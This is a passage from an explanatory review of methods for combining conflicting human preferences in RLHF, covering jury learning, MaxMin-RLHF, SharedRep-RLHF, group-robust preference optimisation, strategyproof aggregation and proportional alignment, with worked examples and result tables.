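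Green's influence is also easier to defend on this view. Two people rank blue below even green, which nobody ranks first. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they strongly dislike blue. A head-to-head vote between red and blue would leave out this evidence.

Placing blue below green is informative if green is a reasonable answer that some people would accept. But if green is just one of several versions of a mediocre idea that the model happened to write, the number of versions should not affect whether red or blue wins. The case for Borda therefore requires developers to choose the candidate answers as carefully as they choose the raters.

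Critics usually object that compromise favours bland answers. An answer that takes no position on a contested question may be nearly everyone's second choice and beat two distinctive answers that different groups value highly. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, since blue's three supporters could have made blue win by ranking red last.

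## Setting the weight of groups: jury learning and MaxMin-RLHF

As the Pell Grant example shows, a small group can lose on a question that matters greatly to its members even when survey weights give it its full share of influence. A developer who wants to protect such a group has to decide how much it should count. Jury learning lets the developer choose how many seats each group gets on a simulated jury. MaxMin-RLHF trains a language model to satisfy whichever group is worst off.

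### How a simulated jury reaches a verdict

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) use raters' past judgements to classify new texts. They tested the method on an existing dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each scored by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters had stated their gender, race, education, politics and age, whether they were parents, and whether religion was important to them. If any score of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

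The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each rater in the dataset would score a new comment. The model combines a language model, which reads the comment, with the kind of recommender system that a streaming service might use to predict what each customer will like.
2. Let the developer state the jury's make-up, such as six women and six men. Twelve seats is the default, as in American courts.
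3. Draw raters at random to fill the seats, predict their scores and average them.
4. Repeat the draw 100 times and take the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

Using the median limits the effect of an unusual draw or a few badly predicted jurors, but it cannot correct an error that affects most of them.

A group's influence depends on how many jury seats it has, not on how many raters it has in the dataset. If the developer assigns seats by population share, the jury has much the same effect as survey weights. The developer can also vary the seats by subject, for example by reserving six for women when a comment mentions the #MeToo movement.

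Suppose the model predicts that men would give a comment an average score of 0.6 and women 1.6, and the platform removes comments that score 1 or more. A jury of 12 with three women averages 0.85, so the comment stays. With five women, the average is 1.02 and the platform removes it. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, so a developer can see how much the result depends on who is on the jury.

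On unseen comments, the model's predictions of individual raters' scores were wrong by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was wrong by 0.90. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was wrong by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from identifying the individual rater. This fits the finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that demographic characteristics predict a person's ratings poorly. The ordinary classifier also made larger errors for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). Jury learning nearly closed this gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

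For 550 comments that ten people had scored, the model's predictions of the average score were off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. If the ten individual errors were independent, averaging would have reduced the error from 0.61 to about 0.19, so the whole jury probably shares some of the error, and adding jurors would not remove that part.

### The juries that moderators chose

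Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to each design a jury for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. In the original dataset, 74% of the raters of a typical comment were white. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their share in the dataset, or about three-quarters of the seats, and gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments had targeted. In Coyne's terms, these juries were diverse but not representative of the American public.

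The juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. They had the most effect on contested comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose classification changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

However, the comparison changed both the make-up of the jury and the method of prediction. A simulated jury with the dataset's original make-up would probably have reversed some decisions too, so the moderators' choices may account for only part of the 13.6%.

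Gordon and colleagues did not train a language model to write answers. To use jury learning in RLHF, a developer would have to predict which of two answers each rater would choose and then train on the juries' verdicts. The data would need to link each judgement to the rater's profile, as PRISM does.

### Why one reward model neglects a small group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from what happens when one reward model learns from groups that disagree. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the pool and $p_u$ the probability that its members prefer one answer to another. Ordinary training fits the average, $p=\sum_u \eta_u p_u$. With only two groups, $u$ and $v$, the distance between this average and group $u$'s own preference is

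$$|p-p_u|=(1-\eta_u)\,|p_v-p_u|$$

The fit therefore gets worse as a group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. Suppose 10% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer A 90% of the time, and the others prefer it 20% of the time. The average is 27%, which is 63 points from the minority's preference but only 7 points from the majority's.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend this argument to the trained language model. Under certain assumptions, they prove a lower bound on how much worse the model serves a group than a model trained for that group alone would. They call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But MaxMin-RLHF also trains a single policy, and no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want different answers. It can change which group is served worse, but it cannot remove the disagreement between them.

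They also tested how well one reward model predicts each group's choices, with GPT-4 simulating the raters:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once the majority was twice as large, the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also attributes poor alignment with minority groups to averaging, but leaves for future work any tests on the preference data that companies use.

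### How MaxMin-RLHF serves the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts the raters into groups by their choices, without using demographic information. It then trains the language model:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
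4. It estimates how highly each group's reward model scores the language model's current answers, and finds the group with the lowest average.
5. It uses reinforcement learning to raise that group's score, then returns to step 4.

The sorting is a form of expectation-maximization, the family of methods to which Dawid and Skene's procedure belongs. It requires data that link all of a rater's comparisons to the same code. The final policy solves

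$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model. Ordinary RLHF uses the same formula with one reward and no minimum over groups.

The main experiment used 60 simulated raters, half from each of two groups, and the algorithm sorted them all correctly after four rounds. The researchers then trained Tulu 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the original model by each group's standards. The table shows how often the trained model won for three pairs of groups. In the last column, the first group is the majority.

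| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, 1:1 data | One reward model, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for the second group in every pair, but the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. MaxMin-RLHF probably used the reward models from the evenly divided pool, which would make the middle column the fairer comparison. In that column, its advantage ranges from less than one point to eight points.

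A smaller experiment used film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and one-fifth wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This is a clear improvement, but the experiment did not test what happens when satisfying one group makes the other worse off, because a review can easily be both short and positive and neither group cared about the other's criterion.

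*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that MaxMin-RLHF and related methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but describes some of this work as preprint-level rather than settled practice.

### Learning the values of a very small group

Each reward model in MaxMin-RLHF learns only from its own group, so a small group's model is unreliable. Statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model's typical error is about ten times that of a model trained on all 10,000.

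*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the groups approached parity only once the minority share reached about 20%. The method therefore works worst for the smallest minorities, which most need protection.

Their remedy assumes that people who disagree still have some values in common. All the raters' data train a shared layer of the reward model, which learns a small number of traits, and each group then has its own mixture of these traits:

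$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^{\top}B\,w_u$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that a language model produces to describe the prompt and answer, $B$ contains the shared traits, and $w_u$ gives their weights for group $u$. If there are two traits and the weights add up to 1, a small group's data need to determine only one number.

The researchers tested this method, SharedRep-RLHF, on film reviews and school mathematics. For film reviews, the majority wanted concise reviews, and the minority wanted positive reviews with some preference for conciseness. For mathematics, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score.

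| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A policy trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics, so both methods could still be improved. SharedRep-RLHF helped most when the minority was very small, but in mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. As in multilevel regression with post-stratification, borrowing information from other people can hide what is distinctive about a small group.

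In both tasks, the researchers gave the groups something in common, and software applied the preferences. Real minorities may have less in common with the majority on the questions that matter most to them. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower in mathematics with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so minority size cannot explain all the differences.

### When the groups are already known

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt the same idea to direct preference optimization, for datasets that record each rater's group. Their algorithm adjusts the weight of each group during training. After each comparison from group $g$, it updates that group's weight $\alpha_g$ by

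$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\alpha_g\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Here $\ell$ is the loss on the comparison, $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons come from the group, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. A group that the model keeps predicting badly gains weight. The factor $N/N_g$ prevents a small group from falling behind simply because its comparisons come up less often.

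The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method reduced the loss for the country where it was highest and narrowed the gap between countries, compared with the same training without group weights. In tests with artificial data, it also did better than weighting groups by $1/N_g$ when the groups differed in both preferences and size.

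But the researchers included the group in the prompt, so the model could give different answers for Nigeria and Japan. The weights helped it learn each country's view, but it never had to find one answer for all five. The training data also treated each country's most popular option as the preferred answer, so a country that split 55% to 45% looked unanimous, and protecting the worst-off country did not protect a minority within it.

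### The average and the worst-off group can favour different answers

Suppose a user asks for help planning a funeral. Answer A assumes a secular ceremony, B covers secular and religious options, and C assumes a religious ceremony. The population is 90% secular and 10% religious. The table gives each group's satisfaction out of 10.

| Answer | 90% group | 10% group | Population average | Score of the worse-off group |
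|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 2 |

Averaging selects A, while the worst-off rule selects B. Compared with A, B gives each member of the majority three fewer points and each member of the minority seven more. The worst-off rule would still select B if the minority were 1% of the population.

A developer could also reach B with fixed weights. B has the highest weighted average when the religious group holds between 30% and 62.5% of the influence, which is at least three times its population share. On a twelve-person jury that averages these scores, the group would need four to seven seats. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as an extension of methods that mix several reward models with fixed weights. In MaxMin-RLHF, a group's influence depends on how dissatisfied the group is, instead of being set in advance by the developer.

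The worst-off rule also assumes that a score of 7 means the same for both groups, which raters' comparisons of answers cannot establish. Adding 8 to each of the religious group's scores gives 8 for A, 15 for B and 18 for C. The Bradley–Terry model still predicts the same choices, because it uses only the differences between scores. But the lower of the two groups' scores is now 8 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so the worst-off rule chooses A instead of B.

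The same problem arises when a group's scores are on a larger scale. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) considers two parties dividing a fixed amount of electric charge. They start with equal shares, but tripling one party's cost scale makes the worst-off rule give that party a larger share. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) treats this sensitivity to scale as a shortcoming of earlier fairness methods.

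Mukherjee and colleagues make a mathematical assumption that fixes the scores, but it cannot show that equal scores mean equal satisfaction. A developer could instead measure how much each group gains over the starting model's answers. This is a reasonable convention, but it treats a group the starting model served badly as equal to one it served well.

### Can a small group veto an answer?

Suppose the religious group now gives B a score of 1 instead of 7, perhaps because its members object to seeing the options side by side. The lowest scores for A, B and C become 0, 1 and 2, so a rule that allows only one answer selects C, which 90% of people dislike. A policy can soften this result by varying its answers. If it gives A 44% of the time and C 56% of the time, both groups have an expected score of about 5.6, but the majority still gets the answer it dislikes more than half the time.

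The problem gets worse as the groups get smaller. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a single person with a welfare of 0 reduces the egalitarian objective to 0. If someone gives every possible answer the lowest score, the worst-off rule provides no reason to prefer one answer to another.

Defenders of MaxMin-RLHF can reply that it protects groups rather than individuals, and that the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far any group's preferences can shift it. Ramesh and colleagues accept that optimizing for the worst-off group may be too conservative and may lower average performance. They suggest adding a parameter to balance the worst-off group's performance against the average.

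For example, a developer could give the population average a weight of 75% and the worst-off group's score a weight of 25%. In the original example, B wins by 7.0 to 6.75. If the religious group rates B at 1, A wins by 6.75 to about 5.1. This compromise protects the minority when there is an answer that both groups find acceptable, but does not let the minority impose an answer that most people dislike. The developer still has to justify the 25%, and Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of parameter to future research.

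*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies a similar adjustment for deciding whose preferences to collect. It combines group weights with a parameter that moves the objective from the average towards the worst-off group. It proves that once the parameter is extreme enough, the group weights no longer affect the best choice. A developer who uses a strict worst-off rule therefore cannot rely on population weights to limit a small group's influence. Proportional policies, such as the one in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), instead tie a group's influence to its size.

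### Who defines the groups?

In jury learning, the developer can choose jurors only by characteristics that the dataset records. Some moderators asked for more jurors with a particular combination of characteristics than the dataset contained, so Gordon and colleagues had to remove about 4% of the juror descriptions. A developer could also leave out a group that the decision affects. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that choosing racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up and letting outsiders test alternatives.

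Coyne reads jury learning and the method by Ramesh and colleagues as examples of the authority role, in which raters count because of who they are. But on Coyne's account, that authority depends on random or representative selection, so a jury that a platform has designed for itself does not qualify, however diverse it is. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a platform could invite members of its community to test different juries and agree on one, which would give the choice a better claim to legitimacy.

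MaxMin-RLHF avoids demographic categories, but the developer still chooses how many groups to look for. The algorithm also puts each rater in the same group for every subject. A rater may share the majority's taste in humour and a minority's views on religion, and a single group cannot represent both. A group's average can hide disagreement among its members. If half of the religious group rates answer B at 10 and the other half rates it at 4, the average is 7, but treating the halves as separate groups would lower B's worst score to 4. Sorting raters by value profiles would raise the same question of how finely to divide them.

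Ordinary RLHF is not neutral either, because treating the whole rater pool as one group affects whose preferences prevail. Jury learning at least makes the choice visible if the developer publishes it.

### Can predicted jurors stand for real people?

A rater who scored 20 comments may end up on simulated juries that judge thousands of others the rater never sees. The model's predictions of that rater's judgements may be wrong, and the rater cannot correct them. Gordon and colleagues warn that misrepresenting minority perspectives could do substantial harm. They recommend involving people in audits of the model and reporting its errors separately for each group.

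The best defence of predicting jurors' judgements is that ordinary classifiers also predict people's judgements, but less accurately and without showing whose judgements they follow. That is a good reason to replace such a classifier with jury learning, but a weaker reason to use predictions when a platform could ask real people, especially about the contested comments on which the moderators' juries had the most effect. Simulated jurors also don't deliberate, so they can't change their minds after hearing from someone a comment targeted.

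Better predictions may also require more private information. Gordon and colleagues give the example of sexual orientation, which may matter when choosing a jury but which an attacker might recover from the data. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its moderation decisions, and insist that the organisation deploying the classifier remains responsible for those decisions.

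## Limiting what one rater or group can do: proportional and strategyproof methods

Jury seats and worst-off rules change how much a group counts, but both assume that people report their judgements honestly. Someone who knows how a developer will combine the judgements may be able to get a model they like better by giving false ones.

A rater can dominate a result in three ways. They can misreport their judgements, supply far more comparisons than anyone else, or move the result a long way with a single judgement. Giving each person one vote prevents the second.

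Suppose five raters give an answer scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean and the median are both 0.4. If the last score becomes 5.6, the mean rises to 1.4, which is higher than any of the other four scores, but the median stays at 0.4. Giving each rater an equal vote doesn't prevent this jump. If the fifth rater's true score is 0.6, they can raise the mean by exaggerating it, but not the median.

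Raters who compare answers can't enter a score of 5.6, and in ordinary pooled training each comparison adds only one win to an answer's total. But this limit disappears if a developer fits a separate reward model to each rater and then averages the models. A rater who picks one answer over another 73% of the time gives it a lead of one point, and one who picks it 99% of the time gives it a lead of 4.6 points. If the rater always picks it, the best-fitting lead has no upper limit.

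Honest judgements can also have a large effect when a contest is close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) identifies the most influential votes in Bradley–Terry rankings of models, recalculates the rankings without them, and finds that removing a few votes can be enough to change which models come top. For example, if one model beats another by 502 votes to 498, removing five of the leader's votes reverses the order, even though those five voters did nothing unusual.

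### How a rater gains by misreporting

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Under the Borda count, for example, they can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harm such raters can do and what must be given up to stop them.

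In their model, each of $k$ raters makes $n$ comparisons. An answer has $d$ features, such as humour or length, and rater $i$ values it by a weighted sum of these features, with weights $\theta_i$. A strategic rater chooses false weights and then judges every comparison as a person with those weights would. A method is strategyproof if no rater can use false weights to get a policy that is better according to their true weights.

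MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model to satisfy the worst-off group, fails this test. The table shows an example from the proof in which each of two raters represents a group.

| Answer | Rater 1's true value | Rater 1's false report | Rater 2's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The worst-off rule compares the lower value for each answer. With honest reports, these values are 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so the rule selects A. If rater 1 pretends that A is worthless, A's lower value falls to 0 and the rule selects B, which rater 1 prefers.

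Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that a single strategic rater can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment" with the raters' combined benefit. Their proof concerns a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which adds up the raters' estimated rewards and allows for errors in the estimates. In a simplified version with eleven raters, ten value answer A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.01. If the eleventh rater pretends to value B at slightly more than 1, the method selects B and the raters lose 99% of the possible benefit. To do this, the rater only has to pick B about 73% of the time instead of slightly over 50%.

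The proof is sound, but in it one person can claim preferences as strong as everyone else's combined. If the developer first rescaled all the raters' rewards to the same range, a liar could not outweigh ten people who agreed with each other. But rescaling also discards honest information about how much an answer matters to someone.

The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often real raters misreport. A contractor paid by the task who never uses the finished model has little reason to misreport, and a false judgement may fail a quality check. The incentive is stronger for volunteers who rate answers on a political subject they care about, especially if they can organise.

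### The price of ruling out misreports

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule always picks a definite winner and three or more candidates can win, voters can manipulate it unless it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter decides. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this result to show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit.

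Suppose the first of five raters values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. If the first rater is the dictator, the model gives A, which has a total value of 1, even though B has a total value of 4.99. With 40 raters, no strategyproof method could guarantee more than 2.5% of the best total. This limit comes from the least favourable preferences, and a strategyproof method may do much better on ordinary ones.

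Under random dictatorship, the developer draws one rater at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so one rater decides the answer. Nobody gains by lying, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is drawn, and then an honest report gets them the answer they want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule.

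But suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and all ten value an eleventh answer at 0.99. Random dictatorship never selects the eleventh answer, because nobody ranks it first. The total benefit is therefore always 1, whereas the eleventh answer would give 9.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to extend their limit to randomised methods.

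### Taking the median of the raters

Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small incentive to misreport. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that best explains a rater's choices. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the rater's reported weights. More comparisons give a smaller region.
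3. For each possible policy, take one set of weights from every region and find the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for all such choices, and record the policy's lowest score.
4. Choose the policy with the highest of these lowest scores.

The median removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose three raters give humour weights of 2, 1 and −1. The median is 1, so the model becomes more humorous. The rater who dislikes humour could report −100 and the median would still be 1. Pretending to like humour would not lower it either.

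This argument requires that the policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. But real answers involve trade-offs. For example, an answer can rarely become both more detailed and shorter. A rater might then gain by misreporting one preference to get more of another feature, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

When the assumption holds, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is

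$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the comparisons shown to rater $i$ cover more of what a policy might generate. Some incentive remains because errors in the estimates can change which way a median points, but it shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the policy falls short of the one with the highest average benefit:

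$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+c\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second from errors in the estimates. The second term grows with the number of raters. A developer who doubled the pool would need about four times as many comparisons from each person to keep it the same, or eight times as many in total. PRISM collected about 49 scores per rater, while reward models built on language models use thousands of features, so estimating everyone's weights separately is unrealistic without some way to reduce the number of features.

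The first term has a more basic problem. The March 2025 preprint relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, for any distribution of preferences without extreme tails. This is true of symmetrical distributions but not of lopsided ones. In the Pell Grant example, students gain 1.2 points on average from reading about the grant, but the median is a loss of 1 point, however many students take part. The median method would therefore leave the information out, as a majority vote would. Using the median to limit the effect of one person's exaggeration also limits the influence of a minority with a strong and honest preference.

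Payment can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to peer-prediction methods, which pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. One of these, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. A simpler method pays two raters when they agree, but on a question of values this could reward members of a minority for guessing what the majority thinks.

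### Answering in proportion to opinion

Strategyproof methods limit what a rater can gain by lying, but a narrow majority of honest raters can still fully determine the model's answer. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A and 49% prefer B. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF produces a model that always gives A, and so does a maximal lottery. If 2% of the raters switched from A to B, the model would always give B.

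*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Nash learning from human feedback), by Kihyun Kim and colleagues at MIT and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, starts from a near-tie like this one. The penalty used in practice makes the result less extreme. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A about 60% of the time with a penalty of 0.1 and 98% of the time with a penalty of 0.01. A penalty of 1 would reproduce the 51% exactly, but when there are more than two answers, no penalty is guaranteed to reproduce the raters' split.

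Kim and colleagues propose two axioms, or conditions that a method should always meet. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same answer first, whatever else its members have in common. Let $w_k$ be the share of raters whose favourite is answer $y_k$, and $\pi(y_k)$ the probability that the model gives it. Population-proportional alignment requires

$$\pi(y_k)\ge\alpha\,w_k$$

for every answer, where $\alpha$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. At $\alpha=1$, the probabilities equal the shares. At $\alpha=0.5$, a favourite of 20% of raters must appear at least 10% of the time.

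Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can achieve if all its members misreport together. If $\pi'$ is the policy that results, then

$$\pi'(y_k)\le\gamma_1 w_k+\gamma_2,\qquad \gamma_1>0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$$

With $\gamma_1=1$, a group can never get more than its share. With $\gamma_1=0.5$, a group of 20% can never get more than 60%. The axiom limits the final probability of the group's favourite, so members may still gain by lying.

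Ordinary RLHF and maximal lotteries fail both conditions. Random dictatorship fully meets both, because it draws one rater at random and so chooses each answer with a probability equal to the share of raters who like it best. But the developer has to know each rater's favourite answer.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

If the data do not link comparisons to raters, different populations can look exactly the same. Kim and colleagues give an example with three answers:

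| Population | Rankings | Share who rank A, B and C first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-third each: A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 2 | Two-thirds: A, B, C; one-third: C, B, A | 67%, 0%, 33% |

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer B to C. More anonymous comparisons would only measure these three figures more precisely. A third of the first population ranks B first, but nobody in the second does, so no method based on these comparisons alone can give the right proportions for both.

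With rater codes, the developer could tell the two populations apart. If each person compares A with B and A with C, and the codes link the two choices, the developer can count the people who chose A both times. They make up one-third of the first population and two-thirds of the second.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no method that minimises an average loss over the data, as ordinary training does, can reliably estimate how much the strength of preferences varies across raters.

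An even split between two answers may mean that the public has two firm camps, that everyone chooses at random, or that people think the answers are equally good but have to pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall balance. Asking the same rater again identifies lasting disagreement, because members of firm camps would repeat their answer, while people who choose at random would do so only half the time. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference. The researchers tested their methods only on artificial data.

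Strong assumptions can sometimes replace rater codes. In a small experiment with two raters, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered each rater's preferences from anonymous comparisons. It fitted a mixture of two models, using the correct formula for how the raters chose. A developer with thousands of raters would have to guess both the number of groups and the formula, and a wrong guess could lead the developer to identify groups that do not exist.

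### Estimating shares from head-to-head votes

Kim and colleagues designed their algorithm for anonymous data, so it can only work out the largest share that each group could have. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to each of its rivals. A's share of first choices therefore cannot exceed its vote share in its worst head-to-head contest:

$$w_i\le u_i=\min_{y\ne y_i}P(y_i\succ y)$$

The algorithm gives each answer a probability in proportion to this upper limit:

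$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In both populations above, the upper limits are two-thirds for A and one-third each for B and C. The model therefore gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Each favourite gets at least three-quarters of its proper share in either population, but B appears a quarter of the time even in the population where nobody ranks it first.

The algorithm does better in the example with three colours, in which three of five people rank blue first and two rank red first. Red's worst head-to-head result is 40%, blue's is 60% and green's is 0%. The model names blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching the shares of people who rank each first. The Borda count always chooses red, and the maximal lottery always chooses blue.

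Kim and colleagues give an example of how a group can manipulate the Borda count. In their population, 30% of people rank the answers A, B, C; 45% rank them B, A, C; and 25% rank them C, A, B. The largest group then pretends to rank A last. The table applies the proportional formula to the same case.

| Answer | First-choice share | Borda, honest | Borda, after the lie | Proportional, honest | Proportional, after the lie |
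|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100% | 0% | 44% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 0% | 100% | 36% | 45% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

Under the Borda count, lying makes B go from never appearing to always appearing. Under the proportional formula, it raises B only from 36% to 45%, the group's true share. The group still gains, so the method is not strategyproof. The researchers prove that a group with share $w$ can never get more than $(1+w)/2$.

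The guarantee of proportionality can be weak when there are many answers. Suppose every head-to-head vote is an even split. The data then give no reason to favour any answer, but half of the raters may rank one answer first and the other half rank it last. If there are 20 answers and each is given equally often, that answer appears only 5% of the time, a tenth of its proportional share of 50%. Kim and colleagues prove that no algorithm using anonymous comparisons can guarantee more than $2/M$ of each group's share in every case, where $M$ is the number of answers.

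Paraphrases are a problem for the algorithm too. Suppose 40% of raters prefer A to B, and the developer adds a second version of A that everyone likes as much as the first. Each version still gets 40% against B, so the upper limits are 40% for each version of A and 60% for B. The two versions together now appear 57% of the time. Random dictatorship would keep their total at 40%, because A's supporters would divide between them.

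The missing information can also help a compromise. In the earlier example of ten raters with ten different favourites, the shared second choice wins 90% of the votes against each favourite. The algorithm chooses it 47% of the time, whereas random dictatorship never does. But the proportionality axiom covers only first choices, and Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences for future work.

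### Films, colours and writing styles

The researchers also added a setting, $\beta$, that moves the policy towards the majority winner:

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i\,e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j u_j\,e^{\beta u_j}}$$

At $\beta=0$ this is the original algorithm. At very high values of $\beta$, the model always gives the answer whose worst head-to-head result is best, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. No method can both always choose the Condorcet winner and satisfy the proportionality axiom, because always giving one answer leaves no probability for the answers other raters prefer.

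The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, the researchers drew 100,000 comparisons and measured how often people would prefer the recommended film to one picked at random. RLHF scored 77.8% and Nash learning 77.1%, but both gave at least one group's favourite film zero probability. As $\beta$ rose from zero, the new method's score increased from 59.9% to 77.8%, but its policy became less proportional, with the lowest ratio of any film's probability to its share of first choices falling from 0.49 to 0.

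Misreporting by one group raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. With $\beta=1$, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three tasks. In the first, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the other two, 80% of the simulated people wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted the opposite. One of these tasks contrasted simple and advanced answers, and the other contrasted friendly and unfriendly ones. The win rate is how often people would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. The second figure in each cell is the lowest ratio of probability to share.

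| Task | Proportional, $\beta=0$ | Proportional, $\beta=1$ | Direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6%; 0.088 | 84.3%; 0.0003 | 85.7%; 0.0000 |
| Level of expertise | 76.1%; 0.143 | 76.4%; 0.127 | 77.0%; 0.132 |
| Friendliness | 84.0%; 0.501 | 85.3%; 0.364 | 84.8%; 0.379 |

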